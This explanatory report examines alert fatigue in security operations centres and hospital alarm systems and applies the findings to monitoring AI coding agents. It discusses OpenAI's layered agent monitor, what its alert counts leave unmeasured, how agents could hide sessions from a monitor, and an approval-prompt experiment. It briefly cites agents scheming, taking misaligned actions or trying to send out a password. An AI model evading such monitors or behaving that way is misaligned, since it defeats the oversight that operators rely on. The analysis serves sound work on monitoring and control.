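OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents produces very few alerts. Tarre reports in SecurityBrief New Zealand that the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions in the five months to March 2026. About 1,000 sessions led to moderate-severity alerts, many of them from employees testing the monitor. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming by a model.

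These figures do limit how common false alarms can be. Even if all 1,000 alerts were false and there were only 10 million sessions, the false positive rate at moderate severity would be 0.01% per session. Reviewers would have had about seven alerts a day, far fewer than in most of the examples so far. The figures don't give the precision of those alerts or the number of alerts at lower severity levels.

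The alert counts also don't show how much the monitor missed. Suppose there were 20 million sessions and an agent seriously misbehaved in one of every 100,000, or 200 in total. A monitor with 90% recall would raise 180 correct alerts, and one with 10% recall would raise 20. A total of 1,000 alerts could include either number. A low alert count could mean that the agents behaved well, that the monitor missed most of their misbehavior, or that its threshold for moderate severity was high.

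OpenAI did not publish a miss rate on real traffic with these figures. Its main evidence was that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as other incidents. This is reassuring about misbehaviour that people notice but, as with Anthropic's 52 actions, reveals little about what they overlook. In July, OpenAI replayed a small number of past incidents with newer safeguards. These caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses low severity.

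A monitor also can't raise alerts about sessions it never receives or that an agent hides from it. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe three weeks of testing for such gaps, in which they found several new vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's monitoring system, which by October 2026 had four automated layers before any human response. The first uses probes that read signals inside the model, the second is a reviewing model, and the other two investigate further. If each layer examined only what the previous one had flagged, and flagged 10% of the harmless sessions and 95% of the dangerous ones it examined, people would receive alerts about one harmless session in 10,000. The four layers together would still miss about 19% of dangerous sessions, although each missed only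 5% of those it examined.

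## What happens in security teams when most alerts are false?

Security operations centres (SOCs) are teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. Their tools overlap, as an agent's monitors do. Network sensors, firewalls and software on individual machines may all raise alerts about the same event, and a central system collects them. In many centres, junior analysts sort the alerts and escalate the difficult ones to senior colleagues, so the analysts form a cascade too. These teams have worked for decades with the low precision that Axelsson's argument predicts.

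### 115 million alerts at one research centre

The National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois has more than 17,000 active users and a security team of nine. Yang and colleagues (not the group that retested AmPermBench) analysed 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network monitor raised between April 2018 and July 2022. That total excludes alerts from the centre's other tools.

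The monitor averaged about 135,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. Better rules may explain some of the drop, but a wave of scanning by hijacked computers in 2018 had inflated the earlier figure. The researchers then looked for the causes of the 14.4 million alerts in the later period.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
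| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The shares for failed attempts and benign triggers are minimums, because the researchers counted only clear cases. The 0.01% share depends mostly on one noisy attack, which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts behind that figure. Two other attacks produced the rest. Without the noisy attack, the share would be about one alert in a million.

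About three quarters of the benign triggers came from either outside security firms testing the centre's defences with its permission or failures in the monitor's own logging. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, which made attempts on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up and not documented.

From 2020, the centre also had a router that automatically blocked addresses when their alerts matched high-confidence attack patterns. It handled 45% of the alerts in the later period, leaving about 13,800 a day. Even if all nine team members had spent eight hours every day on the remaining alerts alone, they would have had about 19 seconds for each.

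The centre had designed the router to block only high-confidence attacks, yet about 39% of the alerts the router handled were benign triggers. Some came from scans by hired testers, and mistakenly blocking those probably does little harm. An agent monitor with the same share of mistaken blocks would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

### The attacks that raised no alert

Eleven attacks succeeded during the four years, and the network alerts could not detect four of them. In all four, the intruder used a real user's account, for example to steal a small amount of data or send a few phishing emails. Users noticed two of these attacks, and the team learned of the others from sources such as a mailing list for network administrators.

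The monitor's alerts led the team to the other seven. In one of these, someone mining cryptocurrency through an internal account triggered a single alert on a day with almost 25,000, and the team still found it. After missing an earlier case of mining, the team had written the rule that caught this one. Unusual alerts may also be easier to spot among many others. In the three attacks where Yang and colleagues could check this, the affected machines had unusually rare combinations of alerts.

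None of the eleven known failures at this centre was clearly a case of staff dismissing an alert about an attack in progress. Most came from attacks that raised no alert, so fewer false alarms would not have fixed them directly. But the eleven would not include an attack whose alert staff wrongly dismissed and which nobody discovered later. Some of the 3.4 million unexplained alerts could have come from such attacks.

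Analysts can take hours to recognise a real attack after the first alert. In November 2021, an intruder entered a database server at 3:42 a.m. through an account with no password, which raised no alert. Alerts began two minutes later, when the server started scanning other computers, but an analyst recognised the attack only at 7:11 and then cut the server off. The same attacker had scanned the network on five days about a month earlier, and nobody had paid attention to the five resulting alerts.

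Fatigue could explain a delay like this, but so could the time of day when the attack began. In records going back to 2002, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but the team discovered most attacks during working hours, especially between eight and ten in the morning.

### Do security staff mind false positives?

Two interview studies seem to disagree about whether false positives are a major problem. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 18 analysts and managers about the problems of their centres, and 15 of them said that false positives were not a major issue. Three years later, the analyst quoted in the first section told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of alarms were false positives and that the team still had to look at them.

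Differing definitions explain part of the conflict. Most of those "false positives" were benign triggers. An analyst who counts benign triggers as correct alerts can receive thousands of them and still report few false positives. Kokulu and colleagues define a false positive as legitimate activity that a system classifies as malicious, which would cover many benign triggers, but their participants may have used a narrower definition.

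The studies also asked about different things. A team can receive mostly false alerts and still cope with them. In a survey of 20 practitioners by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found that most intrusion detectors produced an overwhelming number of alerts. But only six thought current intrusion detectors were inadequate for detecting attacks, and seven disagreed.

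Two of the ten managers and one of the eight analysts in Kokulu's study called false positives a major issue. These counts don't suggest that the managers were playing down a problem their analysts had to live with.

Both groups complained about missing context. The most common complaint in Kokulu's interviews was that staff could not see which devices were on the network or how they were connected, which makes benign triggers hard to recognise. One of Alahmadi's interviewees described investigating a flood of unusual traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Nobody had told the team about the tool, and even the networking team at the next desks didn't know about it.

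These interviews can't show how common either view is, because both studies recruited partly through personal contacts. But they suggest that asking staff whether they have "too many false positives" is a poor way to measure their workload. Asking how many alerts they opened and what they did about each would avoid most of the confusion.

### Right decisions with the wrong reasons

Opinions about alerts also don't show how well people judge them. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at one European centre six cases built from the centre's real alarms. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each alarm was true or false and to write down why.

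The 12 analysts made the right decision 60 times out of 72 (83%), but they correctly explained only 22 of those 60 decisions (37%). In one case, a firewall rule for software developers had set off the alarms. Eleven analysts correctly called the alarms false, but only one could explain why.

The 83% is less impressive than it sounds, because four of the six cases were false alarms and someone who called every alarm false would have scored 67%. On the two real threats, the analysts were right 19 times out of 24, wrongly dismissed the threat four times, and gave no answer once. Three of the four wrong dismissals concerned a machine that had tried to contact an attacker's server.

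Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts relied more on intuition than on technical evidence. When most alarms are false, an analyst who dismisses whatever looks normal will usually be right, but will also miss an attack that looks normal. More experienced or more confident participants did not reliably give better explanations. One confident participant finished in 18 minutes without examining the alerts' detailed fields. Many participants said information was missing, although nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the company's device list.

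Some analysts may have understood an alarm but explained it badly in writing. They also couldn't talk to colleagues, which they normally do when unsure, and had about five minutes per case. The errors show that people can misjudge real alarms even in a short exercise where a third of the cases are real, a far higher share than in their daily work. They aren't evidence of alert fatigue, because the researchers did not compare fresh analysts with tired ones.

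### The Target breach

The best-known example of an unheeded alert comes from the US retailer Target, where attackers installed software on the network in 2013 to steal customers' payment card data. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a detection tool that Target had recently bought for $1.6 million found the software and raised an alarm. Target's security team in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action.

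The breach shows that a correct alert can reach the people responsible and still fail to stop an attack, but it is unclear whether alert fatigue was the cause. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm, while Kokulu and colleagues write that it failed to act "for unknown reasons". Attributing the failure to fatigue would require knowing how many alerts the team was handling, how many earlier ones had been false and what staff made of this one. Unclear responsibility between the two teams could have had the same result.

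A single breach also can't show how often staff fail to act on alerts. People study the Target alarm because the attack succeeded, and they study alarms that staff handled correctly much less.

False alarms may also have contributed by discouraging Target from automating its response. Its staff had switched off a function that could have deleted the malicious software automatically. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most centres avoid such automatic responses because false positives have made them distrust their tools and they fear disrupting the business. If Target's staff had the same reasons, false alarms helped the attackers even if the Minneapolis team was not tired of alerts.

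### Grouping alerts

Security teams reduce their workload partly by grouping alerts that seem to have the same cause, so an analyst opens one case instead of many. They also suppress repeats, so after the first alert, the system only counts further ones or drops them.

*Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) studied a company that monitors hundreds of client networks. Its tools raised more than 62 million alerts, of which analysts judged 1.2% worth a closer look. The analysts grouped these into about 150,000 incidents of roughly five alerts each. They labelled 16% of the incidents false positives, and 9% carried a significant risk to the client. The researchers counted nearly all the others as true positives, including incidents that analysts labelled "not interesting".

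The supercomputing centre's monitor grouped alerts before anyone saw them. If an attacker scanned 200 machines, the monitor recorded one alert and left out the list of machines. Yang and colleagues used separate connection logs to rebuild the missing details, which turned 14.4 million alerts into 49.5 million. Grouping had cut the number of alerts by about 70%.

Grouping the alerts had also hidden most of the targeted machines. The grouped alerts identified about 18,000 of them, while the rebuilt ones identified about 69,000. The centre deletes its connection logs after two years because they take up so much space, so nobody can recover the details of older alerts.

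Each group of alerts should at least include a count of them. In the database attack, the compromised server set off 1,100 alerts within four hours, while an average machine set off 0.14. An analyst who saw only "repeated login attempts" would have missed the number of alerts, which was the clearest sign that something was wrong.

### Tuning the rules

Tuning means changing a detection rule so it fires less often on harmless activity. A team can make the rule's pattern more specific, add an exception for a known machine or switch the rule off. Every participant in Kokulu's study did this tuning by hand.

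Tuning a few rules could remove a lot of noise, because they cause most of it. In the data that Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán studied, about 0.5% of 130,000 rules produced more than 80% of the alerts and more than 80% of the incidents that analysts investigated, while most rules never fired. Switching off the noisiest rules would therefore also remove much of the useful detection. Making them more specific is safer, although a very specific rule can miss a new version of the same attack.

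Rules written for the networks they protect may be more precise. NCC Group's *ruling the rules* reports that the in-house rules of the security company Fox-IT had higher precision than the commercial rule sets the company used. Precision doesn't account for missed attacks, so the comparison doesn't show which rules caught a larger share of attacks.

Few people who write detection rules worry much about missed attacks. Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023), in *Alert Alchemy*, interviewed 17 people who develop or manage such rules at nine organisations. All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it raised and 16 by how many were false, but only three named missed attacks as a main concern. Analysts see false positives every day, but they don't learn of a missed attack until someone discovers it another way.

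One company in the study tests new rules on the networks of several large customers. If a rule raises no alerts there, its developers assume it is probably well written and put it into use. But a rule that could never detect anything would also pass this test. The developers know it is difficult to test whether a rule detects real attacks, because the attack may not occur during the test. Replaying a recorded attack alongside the harmless traffic would show whether the rule detects it.

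Workload can also limit how much a team tries to detect. One provider's analysts could handle about 300 alerts a day, almost exactly the number they received. Vermeer and colleagues warn that adding detection rules there could make clients less safe by overloading the analysts. When a commercial rule set produces more alerts than its analysts can handle, the same provider switches off the rules responsible and accepts the gap in coverage.

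Teams tolerate more false alarms when the threat is serious. One interviewee would accept a 50% false positive rate for a rule against truly malicious behaviour. This fits the break-even calculation in the section on precision, where a larger loss justifies checking less reliable alerts.

Exceptions can also hide attacks. If a team suppresses alerts about the company's own vulnerability scanner, an attacker who takes over that scanner can probe the network without raising them. Yang and colleagues needed help from two of the centre's analysts to list legitimate scanners and old systems, and they still found 384 internal addresses with scanning alerts they couldn't immediately explain. Such lists go out of date as networks change, so each exception needs an owner and an expiry date.

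### How far the comparison with agents goes

Missing context causes false alarms in agent monitoring, as it does in security teams. A security analyst may not have been told about a new scanner, and an action classifier may lack information about which servers belong to the user. In both cases, a record of what is allowed would prevent many false alarms, provided someone keeps it current. A company that runs agents can also expect a few rules to cause most of its alarms, and should check what else those rules catch before switching them off.

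Some security teams use tools that block activity, which resemble an action classifier more closely than tools that only raise alerts. One government organisation in the interviews by Vermeer and colleagues had recently switched from blocking suspicious traffic to raising alerts, partly because false positives were cutting off legitimate connections. The switch protected users' work but left analysts to check the alerts. An agent can offer a way around the choice between blocking and alerting because, unlike a dropped network connection, it can read the reason for a block and try a safer route.

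Agents also leave better records than network traffic does. A network alert may lack the name of the target, and encryption may hide the content of the traffic. An agent's session log can include the user's request and every command in order. A company that keeps the full log can therefore group alarms by session without losing the details.

Failed attempts by a company's own AI agent deserve a different response from failed attacks by outsiders. Strangers scan public networks all day, so a blocked scan usually isn't worth an analyst's time. But if a monitor stops the company's agent from sending out a password, the attempt is evidence of how that agent behaves, and the same agent may be running in thousands of other sessions. A company that dismissed such alarms as harmless failures, like the 27% at the supercomputing centre, would lose some of its most useful warnings.

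The reviewers also differ. SOC analysts are specialists who judge other people's activity, and their own projects don't depend on closing an alert. The person who approves an agent's action is often the developer who asked for the work and is waiting for it. That developer knows more about what the task requires, which should help them recognize benign triggers, but also has a stronger reason to approve the action.

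## What have hospital alarms shown about attention and harm?

Nurses in intensive care are in much the same position as developers who approve an agent's actions. Alarms interrupt their other work, and they often know enough about the patient to guess what an alarm means. Researchers have filmed nurses to measure how long they take to respond, and regulators have investigated a death that followed missed alarms, so hospitals offer more direct evidence about attention than security teams do.

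### 187 audible alarms per bed per day

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every bedside monitor alarm in five San Francisco intensive care units over 31 days. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients in that time, and the monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear an alarm about every four minutes.

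Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm against the recorded signals, and 88.8% were false, so precision was about 11%. These were only about 3% of the audible alarms, and one patient set off 45% of the alarms checked. That patient doesn't explain the high share of false alarms, because even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' were too.

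Many of the correct alarms needed no response. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, and 502 of these were correct. In 334 of the 502, all from one patient, an implanted device had already ended the episode. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and they came from six patients, five of whom died. About one alarm in 320 was an emergency. At that rate nurses could come to expect a false alarm every time, but the emergencies were too serious for a hospital to switch the alarm off.

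### How one patient sets off hundreds of alarms

A bedside monitor takes several measurements and compares each with a lower and an upper limit. Arterial blood pressure alone has three values, each with its own limits. Heart rate can come from the electrocardiogram (ECG), the oxygen sensor or a line in an artery, and each source can trigger its own alarm. Separate software checks for abnormal rhythms, and loose wires and noisy signals trigger technical alarms. In San Francisco, 45% of alarms were for abnormal rhythms, 31% were technical and 24% were for crossed limits.

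One condition can trigger several of these alarms at once. One patient with a lasting irregular heartbeat had a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135, and the default upper limit was 130. Over six days, the monitor raised 15,296 alarms for the irregular rhythm and 15,433 for the fast heart rate, or about 211 an hour. Drew and colleagues point out that a nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message. Most of these alarms were probably benign triggers, since the heartbeat really was irregular and fast.

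In other cases, the monitor recorded evidence that the alarm was false but did not use it. The ECG in these units recorded the heart through seven channels, called leads. A patient brushing their teeth can make the signal in six leads resemble a dangerous rhythm while the seventh shows a normal heartbeat. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one lead showed a heartbeat. The patient who set off 45% of the checked alarms had a weak signal in most leads but a good one in the chest lead.

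Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors check all the ECG leads before sounding an alarm, but did not test whether this would suppress alarms for real emergencies. The check would work like a cascade in which the second monitor has evidence the first did not. Monitors also lacked context that staff could have supplied. The setting that helps a monitor recognise a pacemaker's signals was switched on for only a third of patients with pacemakers.

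### Do nurses respond more slowly after many false alarms?

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. Only 12.9% of alarms about a patient's condition were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on a general ward.

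They then measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. The table groups these alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. The modelled times are estimates from a statistical model fitted to all the responses.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled | Ward, modelled | Ward, observed median |
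|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 8.3 minutes |

The modelled times at least double from the first row to the last, but the observed median on the ward does not rise steadily. The delay on the ward was in the slowest responses. After 80 or more non-actionable alarms, a quarter of alarms went unanswered for over 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes in the group with the fewest non-actionable alarms. Only 58 alarms fell in the highest group, so a few children could account for much of this.

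Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. A nurse might have been slow because another child needed attention. Or the nurse might have learned from earlier alarms that the patient kept kicking off a sensor, in which case waiting was a reasonable decision and not a sign of fatigue.

Bonafide's team followed this with a larger study of 38 nurses and 100 children over 551 hours. Only 50 of its 11,745 alarms were actionable, according to Livernois's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. This time, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not predict response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). I give this result more weight than the earlier one because the study was larger and its model accounted for several other factors.

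Workload and time on shift did matter. Nurses took 3.5 minutes to respond when they had one patient and 10.6 minutes when they had more. Response time grew by 15% with each hour of the shift. If that growth compounds, nurses take 2.7 times as long to respond to an alarm in the eighth hour as in the first.

Nurses also responded faster to more serious alarms, taking 1.2 minutes for lethal rhythms and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* gives an average of under a minute for the actionable alarms. HealthDay reported that slow responses did not endanger any of the 100 children. Nurses can therefore respond slowly on average but quickly to the alarms that matter. But 50 actionable alarms are too few to rule out rare failures. Even if nurses dangerously neglected 5% of such alarms, there would be about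 an 8% chance of finding no such case in a sample of 50.

Bonafide's team suggested that long-term exposure to non-actionable alarms may matter more than exposure in the last two hours. Nurses with more than a year of experience took twice as long to respond as newer ones. Long-term fatigue could explain this, but so could experienced nurses being better at recognising harmless alarms.

*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) examines how nurses responded to almost 6,000 critical alarms from ten babies in a Dutch newborn unit. When nurses were outside the room, they entered within 90 seconds for only 26% of these alarms, although most nurses said that critical alarms were clinically relevant. They received every critical alarm on a handheld device, and they also used what they knew about the baby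 and the readings at a central desk to decide whether to go in. They were more likely to go in if the alarm lasted longer. Half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted ten seconds or less, so many had stopped before a nurse could have reached the room.

### Reminders that doctors have already seen

Doctors also get silent alerts from software. When they open a patient's record, it may remind them about a vaccine or a screening test, and when they prescribe a drug, it may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination. Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of such alerts, according to earlier work cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017).

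Ancker and colleagues examined 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. They tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people receive too many uninformative alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to the same alert over time.

The results for reminders supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Seeing more patients made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders showed no pattern of decline over time, although an earlier study found that responses to an alert about clinical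 trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

If more reminders cause lower acceptance, adding one can reduce the total number clinicians act on. Suppose a doctor gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. A fourth reminder would lower acceptance to 14%, or 0.56 per visit.

However, the study compared clinicians with one another and did not change how many reminders anyone received. Doctors who received more reminders may have had more complicated patients and better reasons to decline. A doctor may also have already considered and rejected a repeated reminder, so declining it again would not show a loss of attention.

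The evidence on drug alerts is weaker because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for acceptance to fall. The effect of repeats was similar in size to that for reminders, but it was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. Nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts more than four times as often as physicians did, so an alert that is useless to one group can still be useful to another.

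### Reported fatigue, and how little anyone has measured

Nurses who report more false alarms also report more fatigue. Ali and Alharbi (2024), in *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, surveyed 216 nurses at two hospitals in Makkah, using a fatigue scale from 0 to 52. The average score was 27.6 among nurses who said that fewer than 30% of their alarms were non-actionable, and 35.4 among those who said more than 70% were.

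The same nurses supplied both figures at the same time. Nurses who are tired of alarms may remember more of them as useless, so the survey can't show that non-actionable alarms caused the fatigue. The scores also differed by marital status to a statistically significant degree, but not by years of experience or number of patients per nurse.

*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 articles and concludes that alarms harm nurses' physical and mental health as well as their work. But the review included articles regardless of their quality, and many of its findings are nurses' own reports, so it is better evidence that the complaint is widespread than of how large the effect is.

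Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues (2023) write in *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* that it is generally accepted that more alarms increase fatigue, but evidence is lacking for the exact link between the two. They add that researchers don't agree on how to measure fatigue.

The share of alarms that staff acknowledge or silence doesn't show how many they overlooked, because some alarms stop before anyone presses a button. Jämsä and colleagues found that staff acknowledged or silenced 18.8% of 6,571 alarms in operating rooms, and they treat this low share as indirect evidence of fatigue. But 28% of the alarms lasted less than ten seconds, and staff could have fixed the cause of others without pressing a button.

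### A death in 2010, and alarms that staff turned off

In 2010, a patient died at a prestigious US medical centre after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. In a finding quoted by Drew and colleagues, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, a federal agency that regulates hospitals, concluded that the nurses' failure to recall the alarms indicated alarm fatigue, which "contributed to the patient's death".

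This link is stronger than the one in the Target breach, where nobody established why the security team did not act. Still, the agency inferred fatigue partly from what nurses remembered afterwards. People who hear hundreds of alarms a day may forget one they noticed, and a nurse may assume a colleague is already responding.

In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in serious incidents involving alarms. The ranking is based only on those incidents, so it doesn't measure the risk per alarm or per patient.

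Other deaths happened after staff had turned alarms off. In one case described by Bråberg and colleagues, somebody switched off a patient's alarms after surgery and did not switch them back on. The patient developed breathing problems that nobody noticed, and died. In another case, a patient died of low oxygen while the monitoring equipment was off. Neither account establishes that anyone switched anything off because of false alarms.

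There is better evidence that silencing and disabling are common:

- In Ali and Alharbi's survey, 65.7% of nurses said they deactivated or muted persistent alarms, and 56% said false alarms had reduced their trust.
- In one study that Bråberg and colleagues cite, 93% of nurses said that fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.
- *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts. In some of them, staff deliberately disabled alarms because earlier experience had shown that the fatigue was unsustainable.

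Silencing an alarm is often the right thing to do. Joshi and colleagues found that nurses paused 23% of critical alarms when they were in the room and 7% when they were not. A nurse beside the baby can see what is wrong and doesn't need the sound. The risk is greater when someone silences an alarm from a distance without checking the patient, or turns it off without setting a time for it to come back on.

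### Fewer alarms, but the same complaints

If the number of alarms causes fatigue, fewer alarms should reduce it. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues tested this in a 20-bed intensive care unit (*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, 2016). They changed the default settings for 17 parameters, such as limits, delays and volumes, and trained the nurses to use the monitors. Alarms fell by about a third, from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient per day.

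The nurses' attitudes barely changed. Of the 24 who completed surveys before and after, almost all still agreed that nuisance alarms were frequent and disrupted care, and half wanted more training. The unit's alarm counts, grouped by type, suggest one reason.

| Alarms per patient per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Types switched off by default | 29.9 | 3.5 |
| Arterial blood pressure | 38.1 | 33.7 |
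| Oxygen level | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| All others | 10.3 | 12.0 |
| Total | 87.9 | 59.2 |

More than 90% of the reduction came from types of alarm that the hospital switched off by default, most of them for brief irregular heartbeats. Blood pressure alarms, already the most common, fell by only 12% and made up more than half of the remaining alarms. The nurses may have noticed little difference because the alarms that interrupted them most were still there. The unit had also moved to a new building with new monitors shortly before the study, which may have affected both the alarm counts and the nurses' opinions.

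Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) tried to fit alarm limits to each patient in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*. When someone at the bedside silenced an alarm that had come up repeatedly in the past 30 minutes, their software displayed a notice. The nurse could then change the limit or close the notice. Heart rate alarms fell by 9.3%, breathing rate alarms by 11.8% and arterial pressure alarms by 15.9%, but oxygen alarms did not fall significantly. Medium- and high-priority alarms as a whole fell by only 2.8%.

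Nurses nevertheless reported spending less time on non-actionable alarms, and fewer said they had seen someone ignore an important one. In Sowan's study, by contrast, a much larger reduction left attitudes unchanged. The software may have helped with the particular alarms that bothered nurses most. The nurses also knew that the unit had introduced the software to help them, which could have influenced their answers. Two of the researchers worked for Philips, which makes the software.

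Fewer alarms do not guarantee better responses either. MDedge reported from a 2017 conference that staff in one intensive care unit responded considerably worse after a doctor changed the alarm settings. Training staff has had modest success. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found that the share of alarms nurses handled effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after a hospital introduced a manual. Nurses still silenced, delayed, ignored or deactivated more than half of the alarms without dealing with the cause.

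Another approach is to make alarms easier to check without changing the alarms themselves. McFarlane, Doig and colleagues (2018), in *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, argue that nurses ignore alarms partly because finding out what one means takes too much effort. They gave 16 nurses a wearable device that displayed alarm information, and had each nurse care for five simulated patients with and without it. With the device, the median response time to important alarms fell from 8.12 to 3.27 minutes.

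This fits the break-even rule from the section on precision: an unreliable alarm is more worth checking when the check takes less effort. But the trial was short, and the lead researcher worked for Philips. Nurses might also come to ignore the device after months of false alarms, as happens with other alerts.

None of these studies shows that patients became safer. Sowan and colleagues measured alarms and attitudes, and McFarlane and colleagues used simulated patients. Ruppel and colleagues reviewed deaths and resuscitations and found no alarm-related harm before or after the change. But the second period included 659 patients, so the result is compatible with a true rate of harm of up to about one patient in 220. A hospital can be fairly confident that new settings will reduce the number of alarms, but these studies give little evidence on whether the settings will prevent or cause deaths.

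### Which lessons carry over to AI agents

Bråberg and colleagues report that constant noise causes headaches and physical exhaustion in nurses. Silent messages about an agent would not cause these problems. But the reminders in Ancker's study were silent, and clinicians who received more of them accepted a smaller share, so too many alerts can probably reduce attention even without noise.

Timing matters for silent alerts too. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another purpose. One said the existing alerts caused no fatigue because staff didn't rely on them. If a company asks its reviewers only whether alerts tire them, they could say no because they have stopped using the alerts.

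Nurses' response times do not carry over to agent monitoring. A nurse may have to finish treating one patient and walk to another, while someone reviewing an agent can open its log from the same desk. An approval prompt may appear in the window where the developer is already working. The effort of checking still matters, though. A developer who gets a prompt with only a job number has to look up the job's owner, much as a nurse who gets an alarm with only a room number has to walk to the room.

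Some of the ways hospitals reduce alarms don't suit agents because they depend on human physiology. Oxygen levels and heart rates often return to normal by themselves, so a short delay can remove many alarms. Jämsä and colleagues estimated that waiting ten more seconds could avoid up to 42% of low-oxygen alarms. Waiting doesn't help when an agent has deleted a database, because the data won't return by itself. However, a monitor can hold an agent's command until someone has checked it, which isn't possible with a patient's heartbeat. A slow response then delays the user but does no damage.

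Tailoring alarm settings to individual cases should also work well for monitoring agents. One patient produced almost half of the alarms that Drew and colleagues checked, and a few sessions or users may likewise produce most of the false alarms about agents. Adjusting the rules for those cases could remove many alarms without weakening the monitor for everyone else. Like the exceptions that security teams make, these adjustments should expire, ideally when the situation changes. Drew and colleagues propose that a monitor with a raised heart rate limit should offer to restore the default once the patient's heart rate falls. Similarly, an exception that lets an agent restart servers during a repair could expire when the repair is finished.

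Alerts about the monitor itself also need separate treatment. In San Francisco, a noisy ECG signal first produced a silent message, one of more than half a million that month. If the noise continued, the monitor stopped checking for abnormal rhythms, including fatal ones, and sounded an alarm to report this. A nurse who had learned to ignore technical alarms could leave a patient unmonitored. Claude Code avoids the equivalent problem by blocking an action when its classifier returns no verdict. A monitor that lets work continue after a failure needs an alert that people won't mistake for a routine one.

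## Do people check AI agents less carefully as requests pile up?

The hospital studies included too few real emergencies to show whether nurses miss more of them after many false alarms. Researchers who study approval prompts can instead plant a dangerous request and count how many people stop it. In the largest such test, people stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. But most people approved the dangerous command even at the start, so fatigue explains only a small part of what they missed.

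Companies that make agents already treat approval fatigue as a fact. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the coding tool Cursor, say in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, but they give no measurement. Anthropic and Perplexity both called approval fatigue a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Anthropic and Cursor also offer automated reviewers that replace most of the prompts, so both have a commercial reason to hold this view.

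### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, recruited and paid by a research vendor, worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

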